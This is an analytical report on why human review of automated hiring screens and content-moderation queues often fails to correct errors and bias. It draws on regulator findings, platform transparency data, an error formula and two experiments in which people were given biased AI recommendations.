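# How human review fails in automated hiring and content moderation

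## How hiring screens and moderation queues use human reviewers

Employers use software to score job applicants, and online platforms use it to find posts that break their rules. Both say that people check the results. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews, or formally makes, a decision that software has prepared. In hiring, a recruiter or hiring manager reviews the results of a screen, which is software that scores, ranks or filters applicants before a person does or in a person's place. In content moderation, a moderator works through a queue, the ordered list of posts that software has flagged or users have reported.

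Adding a human reviewer does not by itself improve decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that organisations routinely expect more of reviewers than their working conditions allow. Whether review helps depends largely on which decisions reach the reviewer and whether the reviewer has the time and authority to change them.

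### How common the two arrangements are

The evidence on hiring comes from surveys. SHRM, the American association of human resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in HR, rising to 60% among the largest employers. SHRM's *AI HR 2026* lists screening and matching résumés among the most common recruiting uses, along with writing job advertisements and scheduling interviews. The 27% therefore includes employers who never let software score an applicant, and it may leave out older keyword filters that people don't think of as AI. Large employers also receive more applications than small ones, so the share of applications screened by software is probably higher than the share of employers who use it for screening.

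Platforms keep better records, at least in Europe. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires them to file a short record, called a statement of reasons, when they remove or restrict content. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* shows 3.7 billion such records over six months from 365 platforms, which marked 42% of the decisions as fully automated. The count includes online marketplaces as well as social media.

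That 42% is a rough figure because each platform applies the label differently. For *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected all 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025, about 3.4 million a day. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, although it took them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, while their own transparency reports described extensive automated moderation. *Trading nuance for scale?* (*Internet Policy Review*, 2025), an earlier analysis of 439 million statements, concluded that platforms enforce the vast majority of these decisions automatically. Full automation is clearly common on the largest platforms, but nobody can determine its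 exact share from the database.

### One application, from arrival to outcome

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), talked to more than 30 employers for its 2026 report *Recruitment rewired*. The employers volunteered, so the evidence doesn't show how common their practices are. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. An application to such a company goes through roughly the following stages.

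Applicants first answer a set of yes-or-no questions, which recruiters call "kill questions", such as whether they have the right to work in the UK or a qualification that the job requires. A wrong answer ends the application without human review, even if the applicant misread the question. The ICO does not count this as an automated decision in the legal sense, since the software only enforces a fixed rule and evaluates nothing.

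The software then gives each candidate a numerical score for "fit". It may use a CV, a personality test, written answers or the transcript of a video interview. It compares what it extracts with features the recruiter has weighted in advance, such as adaptability. Many tools then convert the score into a rank or a band. In a case study from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the bands are red, amber and green, and the hiring manager sees each candidate's colour and a copy of their answers.

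Officially, the manager now makes the decision. The manager in the case study was trained to review every score, but opens the green candidates first, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO frequently saw evidence of this pattern among the employers it spoke to. Their managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers, and in some cases did not intervene in those rejections at all.

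Employers buy automated screens to avoid reading every application, and any human review of the rejected ones restores some of that work, so they have a reason to limit it. In an illustrative case, a recruiter who spent just five minutes on each of 10,000 applications would need 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks.

Many of the employers in the ICO's sample had ordinary procedures that let rejected candidates contest the decision and get a person involved. UK law requires more when the decision is solely automated. According to *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the employer must tell candidates about the automated decision and let them make representations, ask for human review and challenge the outcome. An applicant who believes that a manager read the application has little reason to use these rights.

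### One post, from arrival to outcome

Suppose a user quotes a slur to condemn it. A moderator will see the post only if another user reports it or software that scans for likely violations flags it. Otherwise the post stays up without review, as almost all posts do.

When the software flags a post, it estimates how likely a violation is. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) says the software may remove the post itself if a violation is nearly certain, and sends it to a review team if a violation is less certain. *How review teams work* (2024), from Facebook's parent company Meta, gives the same broad account. Software removes a large amount of content, often before anyone has seen it, and reviewers handle what the software misses or cannot decide.

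A post in the uncertain range enters the queue. Meta orders its queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast people are sharing the post, and how likely it is that the post breaks the rules. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* also describes a routing step, which sends items to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. Under this ordering, the post quoting a slur waits behind everything that is spreading faster or looks more dangerous if it has few readers and a middling score.

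When the post reaches a moderator, it appears in a standard layout. Meta's *Training review teams* describes tools including pop-up definitions of certain words and a highlighter for slurs and the names of dangerous organisations. The highlighter saves time, but in this example it would also draw the moderator's eye to the one word that makes the post look like a violation and away from the surrounding sentence that makes the post permissible.

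*Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes a typical outsourced moderator as reviewing hundreds of items a day, deciding each in seconds and working from memory of complicated rules that often change; many also work to quotas. There may be little record of how a moderator reached a decision. In a case that CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, summarises, two moderators had wrongly removed a post, and Meta told its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, that it could not explain why. Moderators did not have to record any reason beyond the category of violation.

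If the platform removes the post, an author in the EU receives a statement of reasons. As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) sets out, the statement must give the facts and the rule behind the decision, disclose any use of automated means and explain how to seek redress. The author can then complain, and the review of that complaint may be the first time anyone reads the post carefully.

### Why law and company policy rely on reviewers

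Part of the reason is legal. Under UK data protection law, a decision counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, which requires a person with real influence over the outcome and the authority and competence to change it. An employer whose process includes such involvement falls outside the rules on automated decisions, so it does not have to provide the safeguards described above. Review therefore benefits an employer even if it never corrects an error, as long as the employer can describe it as meaningful.

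Regulators also expect human review to offer some protection. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* gives the example of a call centre whose software learnt from mostly male CVs and now tends to reject similarly qualified women. According to the guidance, human involvement may reduce such risks. In this example, a reviewer could protect the women only by opening the applications that the software had rejected.

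Revealing Reality (2025), a research agency, found that every participant in its study reacted strongly against fully automated hiring decisions. Participants assumed that people often decide better because they have common sense and can read between the lines. They were more relaxed about light filtering at an early stage, but that is where most applicants leave the process.

The EDPS argues that human review can't make up for weak software. Errors are often too subtle for a trained person to notice, and an organisation that counts on its reviewers may neglect to test the system. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024): the reviewer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, real freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the task. A hiring manager with a dashboard may be able to intervene and have enough information,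 but lack real freedom to overrule the output because of a deadline. A moderator who must decide in seconds often lacks the information.

### Two errors in each setting

A hiring screen can reject someone who would have done the job well (a wrongful rejection) or advance someone who would not (a wrongful advancement). A moderation system can remove a post that the rules allow (a wrongful removal) or leave up a post that they forbid (a wrongful retention). Human reviewers can correct or commit any of these four errors.

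Some of these errors are easier to detect than others. Employers catch many wrongful advancements in later interviews, but they almost never learn how a rejected applicant would have performed. In moderation, a user whose post is removed receives a notice and has a reason to complain. A post that was wrongly kept up is noticed only if somebody sees it and reports it, and the EU database contains no entry for a post that the platform took no action on.

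Automated moderation can have high overall accuracy and still miss many violations. Trujillo and colleagues compiled the figures that platforms reported for their own automated moderation, including precision (the share of items the software flags that really are violations) and recall (the share of real violations that the software flags). Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52, which means that 4% of the flagged items were not violations and the software missed nearly half of the real ones. Accuracy can round to 1.00 despite these errors only if violations make up a tiny share of the items counted. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.99 for user content and a recall of 0.0015, which suggests that the platforms do not all measure the same thing.

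### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology*, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, and experienced radiologists were also affected. Reviewers defer to the machine partly because they trust its expertise and partly to protect themselves, since a reviewer who wrongly overrules the system has more to explain than one who went along with it. Time pressure makes the tendency worse.

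Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. A recruiter who distrusts software scores may reject a strong candidate whom the software recommended, or advance a weak one on instinct.

The second tendency does not cure the first, because overruling the software more often only adds noise if the reviewer cannot tell good advice from bad. If software is wrong in 10% of cases and a reviewer reverses a random fifth of its decisions, then in every 100 decisions the reviewer corrects 2 of the 10 errors and reverses 18 of the 90 correct decisions. The error rate rises from 10% to 26%.

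### A formula for the final error

Four quantities describe the combined result of software and reviewer:

- the machine error rate (e), the share of the software's decisions that are wrong;
- the review rate (r), the share of its decisions that a person actually examines;
- the catch rate (c), the share of the software's errors that the reviewer corrects, among those examined;
- the spoil rate (f), the share of the software's correct decisions that the reviewer turns into errors, among those examined.

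Of the software's errors, a share rc disappears, which leaves e(1 − rc). Of its correct decisions, which make up 1 − e of the total, the reviewer spoils a share rf. The sum is the error rate that applicants or users actually face:

final error = e(1 − rc) + (1 − e)rf

Every number in the following table is invented. The software makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, so e is 10%, and f is 2% wherever someone reviews the decisions.

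| Arrangement | r | c | Machine errors left | Errors the reviewer adds | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0% | – | 10.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Careful review of everything | 100% | 90% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| Careful review of one case in five | 20% | 90% | 8.2% | 0.4% | 8.6% |
| Hasty review of everything | 100% | 10% | 9.0% | 1.8% | 10.8% |

Careful review of every case removes almost three quarters of the errors. Reviewing only a fifth of cases loses most of that gain, however good the reviewers are. In the last row, a person looks at every case and the result is worse than the software alone. An organisation with a fixed number of reviewers can easily move from the third row towards the fourth, because reviewing more cases leaves less time for each one.

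By the same formula, review lowers the error rate only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, or equivalently if c/f exceeds (1 − e)/e. With e at 10%, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a correct decision. If the software errs in only 2% of cases, the ratio rises to 49, and a reviewer who spoils 2% of correct decisions has to catch 98% of the errors just to keep the error rate from rising. Reviewing a larger share of decisions increases the benefit or the harm but does not change this condition.

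Studies and audits seldom measure c and f directly. They often measure how frequently reviewers agree with the software, but this is a poor substitute. The EDPS mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, in which police officers followed the recommendation in 95% of cases. That could mean that the officers trusted the system blindly or that the system was good. In the invented example, the careful reviewers remove most errors and the hasty ones add to them, but their rates of agreement with the software differ by only eight points, at 89% and 97%.

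The formula assumes that each case has a right answer, which is doubtful for many job applicants and for some posts. It gives every error the same weight, though missing a threat of violence is worse than wrongly deleting a joke. It also uses one review rate for all cases, but in both pipelines the rate varies from case to case.

In another invented example, a screen advances 200 of 1,000 applicants and rejects 800, and 10% of its decisions in each group are wrong. The hiring manager opens all 200 high-scoring applications and 40 of the 800 low-scoring ones, with the same c of 90% and f of 2%. Overall r is 24%, and the final error falls from 10% to 8.3%. Wrongful advancements drop from 20 to about 3. Wrongful rejections stay at 80, because the manager advances three or four good candidates from the low-scoring group but wrongly rejects about as many from the high-scoring one. The employer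 gets a more accurate shortlist, but applicants as a group are as likely to be wrongly rejected as they were without a reviewer.

In moderation, nobody examines the posts that software removes automatically because it rates them as near-certain violations, or the posts that it never flags. Moderators spend much of their time on the uncertain cases in between. Those cases are likely to be hard for people too, so the catch rate in the queue is a poor guide to how many errors a moderator would find among the automatic removals.

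## A résumé-screening experiment with biased AI recommendations

An employer can tell whether reviewers correct a biased screen only if it knows how biased the screen is and whom the reviewers would have chosen without it. Few employers know either. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *No Thoughts Just AI* by inventing the recommendations and setting their bias. Participants chose White and non-White candidates about equally without AI recommendations, but largely followed the recommendations when these favored one group. The experiment is good evidence that people let a recommendation decide between equally qualified candidates, but much weaker evidence about what they do when the software recommends the worse candidate.

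### The task

The study recruited 528 U.S. residents through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in online studies. In each of up to four scenarios, participants read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. The researchers chose that limit to allow about a minute per qualified candidate, which they considered realistic for recruiters.

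All five candidates were men. Two were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four had similar qualifications. The fifth candidate belonged to another racial group and had a work history written for a different occupation. The AI never recommended him. Including him helped to disguise the purpose of the experiment, and anyone who chose him had probably not read the résumés.

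The experiment used 16 occupations. Eight were high-status jobs that paid roughly $110,000 to $135,000 a year, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst. The other eight, such as housekeeper and usher, paid $30,000 to $35,000. ChatGPT wrote eight work histories for each occupation, a separate group of 40 people rated them, and the researchers kept the four with the most similar ratings. They then added names and memberships that signalled race. An Asian candidate might have been treasurer of an "Asian Student Union", with equivalent groups for Black and Hispanic candidates, while a White candidate's organisation was called a "Student Union".

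A green tick or a red cross next to each candidate showed the AI's recommendation. The first scenario had no recommendations, and the other three came in random order. In the neutral scenario, the AI recommended one White and one non-White candidate. In the severely biased scenario, it recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. The moderately biased scenario fell between these two. Some of the biased recommendations favored White candidates, and others favored non-White candidates.

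### How the researchers set the moderate bias

The moderate rates came from real language models, using the method of Wilson and Caliskan (2024). Their paper, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, treated hiring as a search problem. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The model converts the job description and every résumé, and the résumés whose lists are closest to the job description's rank highest.

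For the 2025 experiment, the researchers attached different names and memberships to the work histories to make 16,384 résumés. They ranked these against 128 job descriptions with three embedding models, took the top 10% for each description, and calculated what share of the selected résumés belonged to White candidates. They used the average share as the rate at which the simulated AI favoured White candidates. For high-status jobs, it favoured them over Black candidates in 83.5% of recommendations, over Asian candidates in 76.5%, and over Hispanic candidates in 61%. To create moderate bias in the other direction, the researchers reversed the rates.

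The 83.5% figure for moderate bias is the average of 69% for occupations whose workforce resembles the US population and 98% for those whose workforce does not. In the second group, the moderate bias against Black candidates was almost as strong as the severe bias.

The underlying measurements also depend heavily on the choice of names. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used more than 500 real résumés and tested each combination of model and occupation for a significant racial difference among the top 10%. White names came out ahead in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. White men's names came out ahead of Black men's names in every test. However, the White names in these tests were about 5.5 times as common in written text as the Black men's names, to reflect the relative size of the two populations. When the researchers used equally common names, Black names came out ahead in 51.9% of tests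 and White names in 22.2%. The first pattern may still hurt applicants with rare names, but it is hard to say how much of it is a response to race.

More recent audits of chat models find smaller gaps, often in the other direction. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name, and asked whether to call each candidate for a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended calling candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. The models released since 2024 either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models scored résumés with racially distinctive names lower than nameless versions, and others scored them higher.

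These gaps are not directly comparable with the 83.5%, because a ranking with a cut-off at the top 10% can turn tiny differences in score into large differences in who gets through, while a yes-or-no question may not. Still, the gaps make it risky to assume that the moderate condition describes current hiring software.

Evidence from software in use is also mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* describes research on 4 million applications to 150 employers, all scored by an AI hiring tool. In that research, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants applied to jobs where the tool appeared to be biased (Stanford University, 2026). That is a lot of people, but most applicants in both groups did not apply to such jobs.

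### Choices with and without recommendations

Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose three of the other four, so they picked two from one racial group and one from the other. The researchers therefore measured how often most of the chosen candidates were White. The table compares this with how often the AI favoured White candidates. All figures are averages over the three racial comparisons, and the participants' figures are estimates from a statistical model.

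| Recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | Participants, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | Participants, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75.0% | 77% | 70.4% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderate bias for non-White candidates | 26% | 25.0% | 24% | 22.7% |
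| Severe bias for non-White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Participants made similar choices with neutral recommendations and with none. When the recommendations were severely biased, their choices shifted strongly towards whichever group the AI favoured, and every comparison with the two unbiased conditions was statistically significant. The results for moderate bias are weaker evidence of an effect, because three of the eight comparisons with the unbiased conditions were not significant. The pattern did not differ significantly between the Black, Asian and Hispanic comparisons.

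Participants matched the moderate bias closely but stopped 9 to 15 points short of the severe one. In a University of Washington statement, lead author Kyra Wilson interpreted this as a sign that people accept an AI's bias unless it is obvious. A simpler explanation is that participants may have followed the AI equally often at both levels of bias. Suppose they follow it in nine scenarios out of ten. If the AI favours White candidates in every scenario, participants choose a White majority in 90% of them, 10 points below the AI. If it favours White candidates in 74% of scenarios, participants choose a White majority in about 69% (0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1), only 5 points below, a difference that an experiment of this size could easily miss.

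The severe bias was also not obvious from what a participant saw. If software picks two of four equally good candidates at random, both will be of the same race a third of the time. Each participant saw a severely biased set of recommendations only once, and fair software could have produced the same set by chance. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), a summary for the Brookings Institution, concludes that people cannot adequately identify AI bias and keep it out of their decisions. The experiment supports the claim that people cannot adequately keep the bias out of their decisions, but it gave participants very little chance to identify it.

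### Why following the AI cost nothing in a single choice

The four main candidates were about equally good, so a participant who followed the AI still ended up with three suitable people to interview. Following its recommendation was a reasonable way to decide, since participants had four minutes to choose between candidates who were nearly impossible to tell apart. The experiment therefore can't be used to estimate the catch rate or spoil rate in the error formula, which both require decisions that are individually right or wrong.

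The harm is visible only across many shortlists, because all the candidates are qualified and no single shortlist would contain a bad choice. In 1,000 such scenarios for high-status jobs, participants would choose among 2,000 White and 2,000 non-White candidates. At the rates in the table, participants without AI would advance 1,493 White candidates and 1,507 non-White ones. With an AI severely biased towards White candidates, they would advance 1,904 and 1,096, so about 400 qualified non-White candidates would lose an interview.

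An employer may rely on reviewers to prevent discrimination, but a reviewer who checks only whether each recommended candidate is suitable will approve every one of those shortlists. Someone has to compare selection rates across many decisions to see the bias, and a manager who fills two posts a year cannot do that alone. Telling reviewers to read each résumé more carefully wouldn't help much if careful reading shows that the candidates are equally good.

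The experiment did not test whether participants would also have passed over a clearly stronger candidate, because the AI never recommended a weaker candidate over a stronger one. The closest case was the unqualified candidate, but he always had a red cross, so the AI's advice about him was right.

Participants nevertheless chose him fairly often. The researchers started with 575 people and 2,300 scenarios, and removed 345 scenarios, or 15%, because the participant had picked the unqualified man. They treated these as failures of attention, which is a normal precaution in online research. In a real hiring process, the same choices would be wrongful advancements made against the software's advice, and an employer could not delete them. The published rates describe only those choices in which the participant had avoided this mistake. (Another 429 scenarios dropped out because of an error in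 the recommendations shown to the first wave of participants, which left 1,526.)

The candidates were also matched only approximately. Each work history had only about five ratings. The remaining differences between the four chosen histories were small in 12 of the 16 occupations, but large for home health aides. Since the researchers varied the candidates' race independently of the work histories, the imperfect matching probably added noise to the results without favouring either group.

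### Which participants followed the AI

Few personal characteristics affected participants' choices. The researchers tested experience of hiring or managing staff, familiarity with AI in hiring, stated beliefs about the status of racial groups, and unconscious associations between race and status, but none of these improved the main statistical model. In a separate analysis, the AI recommendations and their combination with job status accounted for 91% of the variation that the model explained, and hiring experience accounted for 0.5%.

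Participants' opinions of the AI mattered somewhat more. Those who considered its recommendations good or important tended to make more biased choices. But when the AI was severely biased towards non-White candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who rated the recommendations as poor became 44.6% less likely to choose a majority of White candidates than they were without AI. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, choices changed by an average of 4% when the severe bias matched common stereotypes (White candidates for high-status jobs, non-White candidates for low-status ones) and by 49.3% when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar stereotype more easily than an unfamiliar bias.

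That idea is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from small groups. Only 8% of participants, about 42 people, rated the recommendations as poor, which leaves roughly ten for each combination of job status and direction of bias. Participants also gave their opinions after making their choices, so some may have called the AI important because they noticed themselves following it.

A recruiter can sincerely say that the scores matter little to her and still choose differently because she has seen them, so employers have little reason to treat such scepticism as evidence of independent judgement. Hiding the scores until she has formed her own view would protect her judgement more directly, though the experiment did not test this.

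### The implicit association test as a remedy

An implicit association test measures how fast a person sorts words and pictures into categories. In this version, participants sorted faces or surnames by racial group and words such as "capable" and "unskilled" by status. A person who sorts faster when White faces share a key with high-status words than with low-status words is said to associate White people with high status. The test takes about five minutes, and many employers already use such tests in unconscious bias training.

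Participants who took the test before choosing candidates made more choices that ran against stereotypes about race and status than those who took it afterwards. For high-status jobs, their preference for Black candidates was 13.0% higher and their preference for Hispanic candidates 12.7% higher. For low-status jobs, their preference for Asian candidates was 12.6% lower.

The University of Washington summarised this as a 13% drop in bias and suggested that companies might include such tests in their training. The evidence for that is thin. The effect of taking the test first differed significantly between high-status and low-status jobs (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons behind the 13% was significant. The 13% is also an average over all conditions, including those with neutral recommendations or none. More importantly, the researchers found no significant evidence that the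 test changed how participants responded to the recommendations, although one of the two relevant results came close (p = 0.058; the other was p = 0.62).

A participant can also move away from stereotypes without resisting the AI. If the AI already favours Black candidates for high-status jobs, someone who becomes more inclined to choose them will agree with the AI more often, and the imbalance will grow.

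It is unclear why the order of the tasks had an effect. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices, so the test probably did not work by correcting the people with the strongest associations. Sorting faces by race may instead have led participants to guess the purpose of the experiment, which the researchers had described as a study of efficiency and of how closely AI resembles human decision-makers. A recruiter who takes the same test once a year would not get that hint just before reviewing applications. The test is easy enough to give that it is worth trying in a larger experiment, but employers have no good reason yet to rely on it as a safeguard.

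### The claim that recruiters follow biased AI 90% of the time

The experiment became widely known through its 90% figure. Norton (2026) used it in the headline of an article for the technology site TechRepublic, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. The trade publication HR Dive more carefully specified that the figure applied to severely biased AI.

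The headline is wrong about who took part. The researchers did not recruit working recruiters, though about 39% of participants reported a small amount of experience in hiring or managing employees. Its figure also applies only to severe bias in high-status jobs. Under moderate bias, which the researchers modelled on real software, participants chose a majority from the favoured group about 70% to 77% of the time.

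Even for severe bias, 90% overstates the AI's influence. Participants without any AI chose a White majority in 49.3% of scenarios for high-status jobs. An AI that always favoured White candidates raised this to 90.4%, a difference of about 41 percentage points. In the rest of the scenarios that count as following the AI, participants could have made the same choice without it. Participants also had to choose three people when the AI recommended only two, so even those who followed it had to interview at least one candidate with a red cross.

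It is hard to predict whether recruiters would follow such recommendations more or less often than the participants did. The participants received $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work, regardless of whom they chose, and no applicant gained or lost a job. A recruiter who has to work with the new employee has more reason to read closely, and she may see enough recommendations from the same software to notice a pattern. But she may also have less than a minute for each résumé and have to explain to a manager why she overruled expensive software. Hiring experience made so little difference in the experiment that it suggests experience alone is not much protection, but the question about experience grouped managers who hire occasionally with professional recruiters.

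There is some evidence that professionals do better when they have more time. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) analyzed a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched a CV database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than those of the AI alone, and that more deliberation led to fairer results. That comparison covers gender, not race, and the recruiters were searching for candidates rather than reviewing a finished recommendation. A European Commission experiment with hiring and banking professionals comes closer to that kind of review.

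## A European Commission experiment with hiring and banking professionals

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany used AI recommendations and were paid according to whom they chose. They followed the recommendations only slightly more often than they would have by chance, whether or not the AI took gender and nationality into account. They chose no better than professionals who had no AI, and their choices still showed bias.

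### Applicants with known results

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries to act as applicants. For the job task, each applicant had five minutes to add up sets of four small numbers. Applicants averaged 61 correct sums, ranging from 18 to 120. For the loan task, each applicant imagined receiving 100 points that would grow to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The average was 108 points. The researchers therefore knew how well every applicant would have done, including those nobody chose, which employers rarely know.

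The researchers then used the results to train software that predicts whether an applicant will be in the top 30%. The "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly.

"Fair" here means only that the software did not use gender or nationality as inputs. The researchers removed them after trying to correct the training data for both kinds of bias at once, which gave unsatisfactory results. Other inputs can carry some of the same information. For example, if women in the sample earned less than men, software that rewards a high income would still favour men.

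### What the professionals saw

Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. About half decided whom to hire, and the rest decided whom to lend to. One group had no AI, a second had the fair AI and a third had the generic one.

A short table listed each applicant's gender, age group, nationality, education, income and interview score. With AI support, the table also graded each characteristic on a five-step scale from two minus signs to two plus signs and gave an overall grade at the bottom. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), an earlier conference paper on the experiment, gives an example in which a man gets two plus signs for his gender and a plus overall, while a woman gets two minus signs for hers and a minus overall. The overall grades of paired applicants were never more than two steps apart,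 so nobody had to choose between the best and worst possible grades.

The researchers told participants with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair AI that relying on it would not. They excluded about a third of the professionals who started the survey for failing questions about how the experiment worked. The remaining participants probably understood their software better than many reviewers do at work.

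Participants also had a financial reason to choose well. A hiring professional paid a wage of 100 points, worth €4.30, and earned 4 points for every sum the chosen applicant had solved correctly. A lender received whatever the borrower had decided to repay. Each participant's payment was based on one of their choices.

### How closely participants followed the grades

Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the grades. The grades had a small but measurable effect after the researchers accounted for the applicants' characteristics.

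The table compares the average performance of the chosen applicants with that of the applicants the AI graded higher. The last column gives the difference in euros at the experiment's exchange rate.

| Task and AI | Chosen applicant | AI's preferred applicant | Extra pay from following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, no AI | 59.1 sums | – | – |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums | €0.22 |
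| Hiring, generic AI | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums | €0.84 |
| Lending, no AI | 109.1 points | – | – |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 points | 114.9 points | €0.33 |
| Lending, generic AI | 109.8 points | 119.8 points | €0.43 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than if they had picked applicants at random. Most participants with AI would have earned more by always following it, a clear case of algorithm aversion. But the gain would have been small, and almost nothing with the fair AI in hiring. The AI's advantage may also be smaller with new applicants, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 people whom participants later judged. The researchers acknowledge that without a separate test set they may have overestimated how well the models generalise.

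The researchers had predicted that participants would follow the fair AI more often than the generic one, but found no difference. Participants also did not rate the fair AI as fairer, although the researchers had told them how each version worked. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it.

Participants relied equally on both kinds of AI, but they gave little weight to either. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) accurately reports that people were just as likely to follow either kind, which could suggest that they accepted biased advice readily. The JRC team's earlier summary, *Fair decision-making* (2024), is also accurate in describing participants as having largely ignored the advice.

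### Effects on gender and nationality

Without AI, participants chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. Both male and female participants favoured women, but the preference came from the hiring professionals, since the bankers did not discriminate by gender. This is odd because the hiring professionals had leaned towards men when the researchers asked which type of applicant they preferred.

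The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and, according to the conference paper, turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the paper's wording suggests. In the longer report's detailed results, discrimination against men decreased with either AI, but clearly reversed only among male participants. The original preference was also small, so chance could explain part of its disappearance.

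On nationality, participants without AI leaned slightly towards German applicants, mainly because German professionals favoured other Germans. The fair AI did not change this. The generic AI strengthened the bias against Italians, and the shift was largest among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias without AI. This is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on reviewers to correct software, because the AI moved people towards discriminating against their own group after the researchers had warned them about it.

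It is unclear why the fair AI affected one bias and not the other. The AI gave no grade for either characteristic, so participants could ignore both or rely on their own views. Participants could still see nationality in the table they were reading, even though it had been removed from the software.

### Whether participants overruled the AI in order to discriminate

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude in the conference paper that participants overrode the fair AI to favour the applicants they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. Their results make this conclusion harder to interpret. Participants who said they preferred women or Italians were more likely to choose them, but these preferences had no more influence with AI than without it.

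Both findings can be true. Suppose a better grade from the AI raises an applicant's chance of selection by 5 percentage points, and a participant's preference raises it by another 5. The applicant with the better grade is then selected 60% of the time when the participant prefers that type of applicant, and 50% of the time when the participant prefers the other type. Participants follow the AI more often when its grades match their preferences, even though the AI has not changed how much those preferences matter.

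The conclusion therefore reasonably describes which recommendations participants rejected, but it is weak evidence of why. "Overriding the AI to discriminate" implies that they were reacting to the advice. The data fit a simpler account in which people mostly chose as they would have without the advice and gave the grades a little weight.

Preferences also explain little of what participants did. Among those without AI, the applicants' characteristics, their similarity to the participant and the participant's stated preferences together accounted for about 4% of the variation in choices. Such figures tend to be low for choices between two options, but this one leaves a lot of room for inconsistency. Most of the overruling may have been closer to noise than to prejudice. An employer would need different remedies for the two. Checking for patterns in who benefits from overrides could expose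 prejudice, but it wouldn't help reviewers who can't tell which applicant is better.

The researchers also tested whether accurate software could help a prejudiced manager to discriminate more precisely, an idea they take from the economist T. A. Khan. For example, a manager might hire a man over a woman unless she seems at least 2 units of work better. If she would produce 7 units and he would produce 6, accurate software shows a gap of 1, so she loses the job. Without the software, the manager might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire her. The researchers found no consistent sign of this effect, but their experiment was a weak test of it because the participants barely used the software.

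### Company interests and missing guidance

After the experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops with seven of them. These were volunteers, so their views show what can influence a professional reviewer but not how common each influence is.

Several interviewees said they would put their employer's instructions before their own sense of fairness. One German banker asked whose perspective the decision should take, then answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most interviewees did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination, particularly by AI.

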